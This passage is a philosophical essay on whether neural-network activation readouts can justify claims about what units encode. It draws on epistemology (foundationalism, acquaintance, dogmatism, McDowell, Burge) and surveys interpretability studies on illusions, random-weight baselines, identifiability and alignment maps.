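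This reply seems good for pain, and a readout can support a belief in a similar way. If unit 12 has the value 3.7, the belief that it does is certain to be true. But this supports only the activation report. Whether the value also makes the encoding claim likely depends on how such values are connected with what units encode.

Davidson's thesis also matters less for activation readouts than for pains. A pain is a state of the person who forms the belief, but unit 12's value is a state of a computer, so it cannot give the researcher a reason for anything until the researcher has learned what it is, usually from a screen or a log file. Even if experiences can justify beliefs directly, the experience of reading "3.7" justifies at most a belief about the number. The researcher's evidence about unit 12 therefore consists of activation reports, whether or not Davidson is right about sensations.

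### The thinness of activation reports

Trying to escape the dilemma by using activation reports as the foundation leaves the bridging claims unsupported. The reports are propositional and easy to justify, but even a perfectly justified report contains nothing about what the unit represents.

Philosophers have made a similar complaint about some proposed foundations of ordinary knowledge. Timothy McGrew holds that a person can form the belief "I am experiencing this", where "this" refers directly to a present experience. The belief cannot be false, because the person could not have formed it without having that experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Ernest Sosa worry that beliefs of this kind are too "thin". "I am experiencing this" doesn't specify whether the experience is of pain or of the colour red, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive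 more informative beliefs from it.

An activation report gives an exact value for a particular unit on a particular photograph, and further reports can cover every other unit in the network. But adding reports doesn't make any of them about curves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that people already know essentially everything, formally, about how networks are implemented, which comes down to matrix multiplications on computer chips. Yet researchers still disagree about what the multiplied numbers represent.

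The researcher could add content to the report by writing "Unit 12 had a value typical of curves". This could mean only that the value was close to those for the wheel and the cup, which is a comparison of numbers plus a person's judgement about the photographs, or it could mean that the unit was registering a curve, which assumes the encoding claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar conflict in traditional foundationalism between keeping foundations secure and giving them enough content to support everyday knowledge.

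One traditional response to that conflict was phenomenalism, the view that statements about physical objects are complicated statements about sensations. If it were true, there would be no gap between the foundations and the rest of our knowledge. But nobody managed to work out the translations. An interpretability researcher could try something similar and define "encodes" in terms of readouts and interventions.

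*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, counts a geometric structure in activation space as a feature associated with a concept if its activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. On this definition, a researcher who has shown that unit 12 predicts curves, and that changing it affects how the network handles them, needs no further argument that the unit is a feature associated with curves.

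That narrows the gap, but someone still has to judge when a curve is present or when the network's output "expresses" one. Meeting the definition also establishes less than an encoding claim usually does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a structure that meets it may be only one of many internal representations associated with the same concept. A unit for "one object on a plain background" could also meet the definition for curves if most of the curved objects in the test pictures appeared alone.

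### Direct awareness of a match

Other replies to the dilemma hold that awareness without assertive content can help justify beliefs. They rely on acquaintance, a direct awareness that involves no belief or judgement about its object. A person in pain is usually acquainted with the pain, but may stop being aware of it for a while when absorbed in a conversation.

Fumerton accepts that acquaintance with a pain does not by itself justify the belief that one is in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the example of a person who is looking at a very specific shade and correctly believes that it is fuchsia. If this person is bad at identifying shades, the belief may be only a lucky guess. Fumerton therefore requires acquaintance with three things:

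- the thought that one is in pain;
- the pain;
- the correspondence between them.

None of these acts of acquaintance is a judgement, so none needs justification. Fumerton holds that together they put before the mind everything that makes the thought true, and that no better grounds are possible.

BonJour later became a foundationalist. In 1978 he had dismissed talk of the mind's direct confrontation with its object as a metaphor that treats the mind as a kind of eye. By 2003 he held that having an experience includes an awareness of its content, and that this awareness gives a person a reason for beliefs about the experience. McGrew instead replies that a person uses acquaintance to make the experience itself part of the belief "I am experiencing this", so nobody has to compare the belief with a separate fact.

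Michael Bergmann objects that being acquainted with a correspondence gives a person no assurance unless the person also justifiably believes that the correspondence holds. That belief would need justification too, and the regress would start again. Defenders of acquaintance reply that awareness of the correspondence can change how things seem to the person without any further belief. This dispute is hard to settle, partly because acquaintance theorists treat acquaintance as basic and say little to define it.

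Even if acquaintance theorists are right about pain, their account does not extend to encoding claims. The thought "I am in pain" and the pain belong to the same mind, so it is at least plausible that a person can be aware of both and of how they fit. A researcher can be acquainted with the thought "Unit 12 encodes curves", but the fact that would make it true goes well beyond the recorded values. No one is directly aware of all of that fact, so no one can be directly aware that the thought corresponds to it.

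The researcher isn't acquainted with the activation vector. They see digits or a graph, and on most versions of acquaintance theory they are acquainted only with their own experience of seeing them. That experience could justify the belief that the screen seems to show 3.7. To conclude that the unit's activation was 3.7, the researcher has to make an inference, though an easy one.

A researcher who sees the wheel, the cup and the moon next to high values can see that the photographs match the concept of a curve. The researcher still has to infer that the unit matches it, though this may seem obvious. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a paper on feature extraction, warns against relying on this kind of impression, because people may be able to give a feature a descriptive label even when the feature does not correspond to a human concept, or when the label misses what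 the feature does in the network's computation.

A person could perhaps take in every value and weight of a very small network, such as one with two inputs and three units. They would still need to know what the inputs stood for, and they could not learn this from the numbers.

### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a method that treats neurons as reasons for propositions. It draws on a theory of Leitgeb's in which reasons resemble physical forces. They have different strengths, they can work against each other, and a person can add them up. The method has six steps:

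1. Choose a set of situations in which the network could operate, such as images with their correct labels. Hornischer and Leitgeb call these possible worlds.
2. Treat each proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. "The image shows a 3" is the set of all worlds with the label 3.
3. Record the neuron's activation in every world. The list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector.
4. Give each world a prior probability, usually the same for all.
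5. Multiply each world's probability by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation there, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
6. Compare the odds of the proposition before and after this update.

The strength with which the neuron "speaks for" a proposition is:

D = ½ ln(odds after the update / odds before it)

A positive result counts in favour of the proposition and a negative one against it. To interpret a group of neurons, the researcher adds their vectors and does the same calculation.

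The theory assumes that the number of worlds is a power of two, but the formula also works for the six invented photographs. Each starts with a probability of 1/6, or about 0.17.

| Photograph | Value of unit 12 | e to that power | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 3.7 | 40.4 | 0.44 |
| Coffee cup from above | 3.1 | 22.2 | 0.24 |
| Octagonal tile | 2.8 | 16.4 | 0.18 |
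| Crescent moon | 2.4 | 11.0 | 0.12 |
| Brick wall | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| Ruled paper | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

The probability of "the photograph shows a curve" rises from 0.5 to 0.80, so the odds go from 1 to 3.9 and the strength is 0.68. The probability of "the photograph shows one object on a plain background" rises from 0.67 to 0.97, which gives a strength of 1.45. None of the 62 ways to pick out some but not all of the six photographs has a strength higher than 1.45.

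Here a list of numbers, which asserts nothing, makes a proposition about the photograph more probable. This may look like a counterexample to BonJour's premise 3, but the proposition is not about the unit. "Unit 12 speaks for a curve with strength 0.68" is about the unit, but it is a more elaborate activation report, which summarises six readouts and six human labels. To conclude that the unit encodes curves, a researcher still needs a bridging claim about what such strengths indicate.

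### Whether the results need further interpretation

Hornischer and Leitgeb list ten requirements for a good interpretability method. The sixth, which they call transparency, is that a method should need neither further interpretation of its results nor black-box training. Their method clearly meets the training requirement because, unlike a sparse autoencoder, it only runs the network on inputs and does some arithmetic.

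The method also meets the requirement about interpretation in one sense, because each result comes with a proposition in ordinary language. Nobody has to look at a latent's most activating inputs and think of a name for it. For example, one result from the experiment with LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, is that a neuron supports with strength 2.36 the proposition that the image shows a 3.

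But people or other software supplied those propositions. The propositions about digits came from the dataset's labels. In an experiment on film review sentiment, Hornischer and Leitgeb used a standard sentiment analyser to choose the 25 most positive and 25 most negative sentences. The method also cannot distinguish propositions that are true in the same worlds. If a left-handed person photographed the wheel, the cup and the moon, and a right-handed person photographed the rest, unit 12 supports "a left-handed person took this" with a strength of exactly 0.68.

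The strengths are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the activations. Suppose someone halves unit 12's output and doubles every weight leading out of it. The classifier's answers stay the same, but the unit's strength for curves falls from 0.68 to 0.42. A researcher therefore can't tell from a unit's strength how much it contributes to the network's answers.

Hornischer and Leitgeb seem to accept that their results need more work, since they describe the findings from the film reviews as hypotheses about what the neurons do and then test them with interventions. They ran these tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using 500 new sentences. In the last layer, they changed the five values that most strongly supported the model's original answer and the five that most strongly opposed it. This switched the answer from positive to negative in 97.9% of cases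 and from negative to positive in 98.6%.

Similar tests on LeNet changed 20 of the 128 neurons in its hidden linear layer. Changing the neurons that counted most strongly against a digit moved the network away from that digit every time for nine of the ten digits. Moving it to a chosen digit was harder. Changing the neurons that counted most strongly for that digit worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

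The strengths clearly help to find neurons that matter to the output, but it is less clear that they show what those neurons encode. Hornischer and Leitgeb set many of the neurons to their average value minus three, five or seven times their current value, which may be far outside the normal range. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from simply disturbing the layer. A researcher needs another bridging claim to take a changed answer as evidence of what a neuron encodes at its ordinary values. So when the goal is a claim about what neurons encode, the method does not meet the sixth requirement on the ordinary meaning of "further interpretation".

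Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained three copies of LeNet from different random starting points. The hidden neurons that counted in favor of the digit 3 varied from one copy to another. In all three, each output neuron counted strongly in favor of its own digit, but the method wasn't needed to discover what those neurons stood for, because training had assigned each one a digit.

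## What activation readouts leave undecided

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a claim when it fits some rival claim at least as well. The six values of unit 12 underdetermine the claim that the unit encodes curves, because they fit "one object on a plain background" better. A few more photographs would probably settle that case. Researchers have found the same problem with far more readouts from real networks, and in one network so small they could try every input. Each result casts doubt on a particular bridging claim.

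### One neuron, several datasets

Researchers often name a neuron or latent after what its most activating inputs have in common. The bridging claim is that it probably encodes this shared pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron's pattern can depend on which dataset the inputs come from.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" analyzes BERT's responses to 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, it uses 768 values from the final layer, which people often treat as a summary of the whole sentence. Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among the question-answering passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that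 gave a date and then a historical event, and in the novels, to sentences about somebody taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activation space, or sentences picked at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

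Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest out along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest out along a given direction differ from one collection to the next. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

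Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. For 915 common words and word fragments, the researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in one collection, and almost none would in all four. So a few neurons seem to track a word in all four collections, but most trends in one collection do not carry over to the others.

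The study covers one model, mostly one layer, and one list of values per sentence. Its fairly mild lesson for the bridging claim is that researchers can test a pattern on varied collections and look at the whole range of a neuron's activations, not only the highest.

### Networks with random weights

The random directions in BERT produced patterns as often as the neurons did, which suggests that describable patterns are easy to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. This tests the bridging claim that if someone can describe a latent well enough to predict when it will be active, the latent probably corresponds to something the network learned to compute.

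They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released copies from before and during training. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Heap and colleagues compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the copy from before training;
- a version with new random weights, which had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- a version with new random weights everywhere except at the two ends of the model, including the embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for individual tokens (words or word fragments) at the input.

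In a control run of the trained model, fresh random noise replaced each embedding, so a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of every version and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it. Llama then read passages with some tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random one.

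The descriptions of latents in random networks need not be wrong. A latent might really be active only on the word "river". Any one word is rare in a text, and random layers scramble this sparse pattern without destroying it. Suppose that an activation vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, most of them near zero, and D is the matrix that packs them into fewer dimensions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces:

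Wx = (WD)z

Only the packing of the features in z has changed, so an autoencoder may still find them. Real layers also include nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this kind of structure despite those steps, and may even add to it, but they did not determine which effect explains the main result.

A latent with a good description score in a random network carries information about the text, but the network does not use that information to predict the next word, because it cannot perform that task. The score is therefore evidence for Harding's first condition, that the latent carries information, but not for her second, that the network uses it.

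Trained networks do differ from random ones on other measures. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as it should if later layers respond to more abstract properties than the presence of a particular word. In the random models it stayed lower. The measure is rough, since the noise control had a high spread throughout without representing anything abstract. Heap and colleagues claim that average description scores cannot establish that a network learned the features described. They don't claim that autoencoders miss what training adds, and they tested only one family of models and one text dataset.

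*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several summaries of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success.

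Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but not effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than a random network would produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends using the same analysis of a randomised copy of the network as the baseline. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. A latent or probe that beats the baseline shows that training made a difference, but not which feature the network learned.

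### Counting the explanations of a small network

Descriptions of latents rely on correlations alone. Methods that test how a network computes its output may support firmer conclusions, but they still rely on the bridging claim that an explanation which passes the test probably describes what the network does. In one such method, researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, then interpret its parts. In another, they propose an algorithm, then look for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would.

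Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of a network pass the tests for a good explanation. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the analysis together allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

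Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, or AND, which requires both to be 1.

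An invented neuron shows how the same values can fit two gates. It simply adds its inputs.

| First input | Second input | Neuron's value | Reading with a cut-off of 0.5 | Reading with a cut-off of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5. Unit 12 had a similar problem, which more photographs might have solved, but this table already contains every possible input, so more data can't settle which cut-off is right.

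Each neuron's gate has to fit with the others in its circuit, which rules out some interpretations. Even so, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some neurons' values with those they had on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would after the same swap in the corresponding variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs match. The team tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

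Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

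Some of these explanations are compatible. If two separate pathways in a network can each compute XOR, both are sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions for it. But someone who reads a neuron as OR and someone who reads it as AND disagree about what it encodes. Preferring the simplest explanation would not settle this disagreement, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

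Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. This seems right for some purposes, but it weakens the encoding claim, because treating a neuron as an AND gate and treating the same neuron as an OR gate can both give correct predictions. They accept that their networks are tiny and that large language models may behave differently, but they ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why.

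Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, partly avoid the problem by asking whether two networks share an interpretation without trying to say what it is. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks share an interpretation, each network's activations should resemble those of the other's variants about as closely as those of its own variants.

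To check the method, they wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each algorithm. The method rated networks with the same algorithm as highly similar. The four algorithms that sort the list had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that count. The method also separated two families of language models that earlier studies had found to use different circuits for the same task. This is evidence that activations contain more information about a network's algorithm than the XOR results might suggest. But judging two networks equivalent does not establish what either one encodes, and the method needs its own bridging claim about the similarity of activations.

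### Alignment with any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues linked the algorithms' variables to particular neurons. Many researchers think networks spread a variable over a whole layer, so they first use an alignment map to rewrite the layer's activations in new coordinates. To test for the variable, they swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. The map is usually linear, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions in the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be nonlinear, the test rules out almost no algorithm.

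Their theorem applies to any algorithm for a task and any network that together meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that matches the steps of the algorithm.
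5. The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold, some reversible map aligns the algorithm with the network perfectly. The theorem covers interventions that use values the network would produce on real inputs, or after other interventions of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues think the second condition nearly holds in practice. The third may fail in theory, but real language models seem able to produce every output.

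Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute any variable in the algorithm from them, just as the six different values of unit 12 carried complete information about the photographer's handedness. For each output, there are activations that produce it, so the map can also convert a swapped set of coordinates back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

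The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and a language model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. The team tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, even on sentences not used to train the maps.

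This goes beyond the theorem, since a random network does not meet the fifth condition. It also suggests that the maps themselves performed much of the computation, because these networks could not do the task before anyone intervened. So the bridging claim that a successful alignment shows which algorithm a network runs is false if the map can take any form.

Linear maps gave more informative results than nonlinear ones. In the 410-million-weight model, the most complicated nonlinear map aligned almost perfectly at every stage of training, even long before the model could do the task. The linear map aligned almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy followed a similar trend to the model's performance. A good linear alignment therefore gives some evidence about what this network learned.

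The choice of map also affects where researchers locate a variable. In another task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to determine whether exactly one pair contained equal lists. Linear maps aligned the algorithm's comparisons well with the early layers but much less well with the third. Nonlinear maps aligned them almost perfectly with all three. But none of the maps aligned the network with an algorithm that first copies one of the lists. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

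Restricting the maps means adopting the bridging claim that networks encode variables along directions, which would make a linear match a sign of what they encode. One argument for this claim is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so it can easily use information encoded along a direction. But layers also apply nonlinear steps. Sutter and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that all information is encoded linearly, and they cite several studies that found some concepts are not.

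Researchers who accept only linear maps may miss part of what a network encodes, but if they accept any map, they can find almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled compromise, and point out that earlier researchers had the same disagreement about how complex a probe should be and never resolved it. Activation readouts cannot determine which maps to allow, because both kinds of map start from the same readouts.

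### Different features from the same activations

Sparse autoencoders build in the linear assumption, since each latent has its own direction. Researchers often treat the latents as the features the network uses. This is another bridging claim, and it would be more plausible if every autoencoder learned the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose reported the opposite in a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also cites 2025 work by Leask and colleagues for the view that a model's activity can be broken down into features in more than one way. Hornischer and Leitgeb's three copies of LeNet were different networks, so they might have represented digits in different ways. But when two autoencoders produce different features from the same activations of one network,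 the difference must come from the autoencoders.

Autoencoders of different sizes may learn different features because, as Heap and colleagues suggest, each latent in a smaller autoencoder has to account for more of the input. A small autoencoder might have a single latent for wheels where a larger one has separate latents for bicycle wheels and car wheels. Both sets of features could be accurate, but neither would be the definitive list of the network's features.

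Even within one autoencoder, it can be hard to say where one feature ends and another begins. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* notes that nothing limits how similar two latents may be. In its tests on Llama 3.1, features with similar themes were difficult to tell apart.

Groups of latents may be more consistent across autoencoders than single latents are. According to Hu and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that single features can be unstable across separately trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining certain directions. Suppose one autoencoder has two latents that point north and east, and another has two that point north-east and south-east. The pairs have no latent in common, but they cover the same plane.

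The claim that this plane carries information about the weather could then still hold if we changed the autoencoder, but the claim that the northward direction encodes rain would not. The first claim is better supported but less specific, because it leaves open whether and how the network divides up the plane.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many disputed claims about networks go wrong because the evidence bears on a different question from the claim. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their main example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

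| Evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | It is possible to decode refusal from this layer. | The layer represents or computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the conditions tested. | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work on new kinds of prompt. |
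| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on that prompt. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

Evidence at one level does not justify claims at a higher one. However accurately a description predicts when a latent is active, it provides only observational evidence. Joshi and colleagues hold that showing which concept a feature encodes requires counterfactual evidence, so even a successful intervention is not enough.

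They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with any activation changed, but this only shows what that particular change does. As with Harding's tests, the researcher also has to know that the change alters one concept and nothing else. For unit 12, checking such a claim might mean finding out what its value would have been if the bicycle wheel had been octagonal and everything else in the photograph had stayed the same. An edited photograph could come close to showing this, but it is much harder to change only the sentiment of a paragraph.

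Even the right question can have several answers that fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence usually identifies an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the available experiments. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the class includes hypotheses about sentiment, about topic, and about the combination of the two.

Joshi and others developed an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the varying concepts, apart from their order and scale. As with linear maps, the uniqueness depends on an assumption, here about how the texts vary, but a researcher can check this assumption against the texts without first interpreting the network.

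### Current data and all possible data

Joshi and colleagues compare interpreting a network to examining two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Much of the underdetermination in interpretability may likewise be resolvable with a different test. New collections of text showed that the first reading of neuron 221 was weak. For unit 12, a photograph of tangled wire filling the frame would help to decide between "curve" and "one object on a plain background".

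In other cases, more data of the same kind would make no difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, from sources such as small samples and random variation, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. Larger samples reduce only estimation error. Tens of thousands of interpretations fit the XOR network's behaviour on all four of its basic inputs. The theorem about alignment maps covers every input and every intervention of the permitted kind, even when there are infinitely many.

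Neither result rules out evidence that would settle the question. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests could reduce the number of explanations, for example by requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out. Researchers could also set neurons to values that no input produces, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The range of possible data therefore depends on which experiments are allowed, and nobody has shown that the strictest reasonable set of experiments would leave a single explanation.

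Experiment may never settle the choice between some theories in physics. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two encoding claims were related in this way, one could respond that there is no fact about which is right, as Harding allows for properties that no intervention can separate, or that there is a fact nobody can discover. On either view, readouts and interventions alone could not justify preferring one claim to the other.

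The distinction affects how a researcher can answer someone who asks why the data support one encoding claim and not its rival. If more data could decide between the claims, the researcher can do another experiment. If no possible data could, the researcher needs another reason, which might be the claim's simplicity, its fit with other claims about the network (although a rival set of claims may fit together equally well), or the method's record on networks built to contain known encodings.

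Unit 12 may raise both problems. The wire photograph is evidence about whether the unit encodes curves or single objects. But no further readout can distinguish "curve" from "curve or octagon", because these interpretations differ only on whether a high value on an octagon is a mistake. Even Harding's intervention on the tile would settle this only for someone who already accepts a theory of what makes a representation wrong.

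## Comparison with perceptual knowledge

Sensory experience, like an activation readout, is compatible with more than one explanation. Someone who sees a coffee cup on a table could, in principle, have the same experience while hallucinating. Most people still think that seeing the cup justifies believing it is there, even if the person has no argument that they are not hallucinating. If experience can justify a belief without a bridging claim that links the two, perhaps activation readouts can too, and the regress of justification for an encoding claim could stop there.

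Philosophers have several accounts of how perception stops the regress. They developed these accounts for people looking at hands and tables, so unit 12 is a new case.

### Dogmatism and phenomenal conservatism

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, defends what he calls dogmatism. On this view, a person who has an experience as of a hand thereby has some justification for believing there is a hand, and this justification does not rest on any other belief. The person doesn't have to notice that they are having the experience, or have any opinion about how reliable their eyes are. Pryor thinks it is misleading even to call the experience "evidence", because that suggests an argument with the experience as a premise. Since there is no argument, Fumerton's principle does not apply, and nobody has to supply a reason for thinking the experience makes the belief probable.

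The justification is only prima facie, so further evidence can defeat it. The person might learn that there is no hand, that their eyes are not working properly, or that something else explains why there seems to be a hand.

Some perceptual beliefs lack this kind of justification. A driver who sees that the fuel gauge points to "E" may believe at once that the tank is empty, but this belief is justified partly by what the driver knows about cars and gauges. Similarly, someone sees that a policeman is ahead partly by seeing a figure in a blue coat. Pryor limits his claim to "perceptually basic" propositions, which people seem to see are true, but not by seeing something else. "There is a light ahead" is probably one of them.

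Pryor explains the power of experience to justify beliefs by its "phenomenal force". An experience presents something in a way that makes one feel able to tell that it is true just by having the experience. Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks why any feeling should suggest that a belief is likely to be true. Other critics argue that some vivid imaginings have the same force but do not justify beliefs about a person's surroundings, partly because of how the imaginings came about.

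According to phenomenal conservatism, which Michael Huemer defended in a 2001 book, if something seems true to a person and they have no reason to doubt it, they have at least some justification for believing it. Memories and intuitions, as well as sensory experiences, can therefore justify beliefs.

To serve as an experience in Pryor's account, a readout would have to present to the researcher, with phenomenal force, that unit 12 encodes curves. Under Huemer's principle, the readouts would only have to make this seem true to the researcher, as long as nothing counted against it.

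### McDowell on experience and concepts

John McDowell agrees with Sellars that raw sensory input cannot justify a belief. But *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World* (Valencia, 2025) explains that, for McDowell, people's experience is shaped by the concepts they acquire by growing up with a language and a culture. Someone looking at the night sky may see stars and not just points of light. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argues that the content of such an experience is already conceptual, so the experience can be a reason for a belief.

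Sellars and McDowell disagree about what connects thought to the world. Sellars relied on a non-conceptual causal relation between thought and the world. McDowell thinks this relation is unnecessary because experience is already direct contact with the world. Valencia reports that several critics find McDowell's rejection of non-conceptual content too restrictive.

For a readout to play this role, the researcher would have to read the number 3.7 as a fact about what the unit represents, much as people read a printed word without first noticing the shapes of its letters.

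### Burge on entitlement

Tyler Burge (2003) requires less of the perceiver. He holds that people have an entitlement to their perceptual beliefs, a kind of warrant that they need not understand or even have access to. A person forms such a belief by putting the content of a perceptual state into concepts, without reasoning from a premise.

According to *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement*, Burge requires perceptual states to be reliable, and not by accident. He explains their reliability by anti-individualism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on the perceiver's relations to the environment. Roughly, a visual state represents edges because edges have regularly produced states of that kind, so it is no accident that the state tends to occur when an edge is present. *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* argues that Burge has not established that entitlement requires this sort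 of reliability, and that other theories could explain it equally well. Some philosophers instead hold that a perceptual belief has warrant if it comes from the normal working of a system whose biological function is to produce true beliefs reliably.

A researcher with this kind of entitlement could be justified in making encoding claims without being able to defend a bridging claim, like Alston's dog with the chain. But the step from readouts to encoding claims would have to be reliable, and something would have to explain why.

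### Whether perception needs a bridging claim too

Some philosophers think that perception is less different from reading activations than these accounts suggest. Smithies sets out a rival view, inferentialism, on which a person's justification for believing that they have hands depends on an argument:

1. It looks to me as if I have hands.
2. Things are usually the way they look to me, so in this case I probably do have hands.
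3. So I have hands.

Step 2 plays the same role for experience that a bridging claim plays for readouts. People rarely mention this step, but Smithies points out that they may be taking it for granted. They are also not aware of making an inference, but inferences need not be conscious. Kriegel defends a related position, that perceptual beliefs are justified partly by justified background beliefs that certain experiences indicate the truth.

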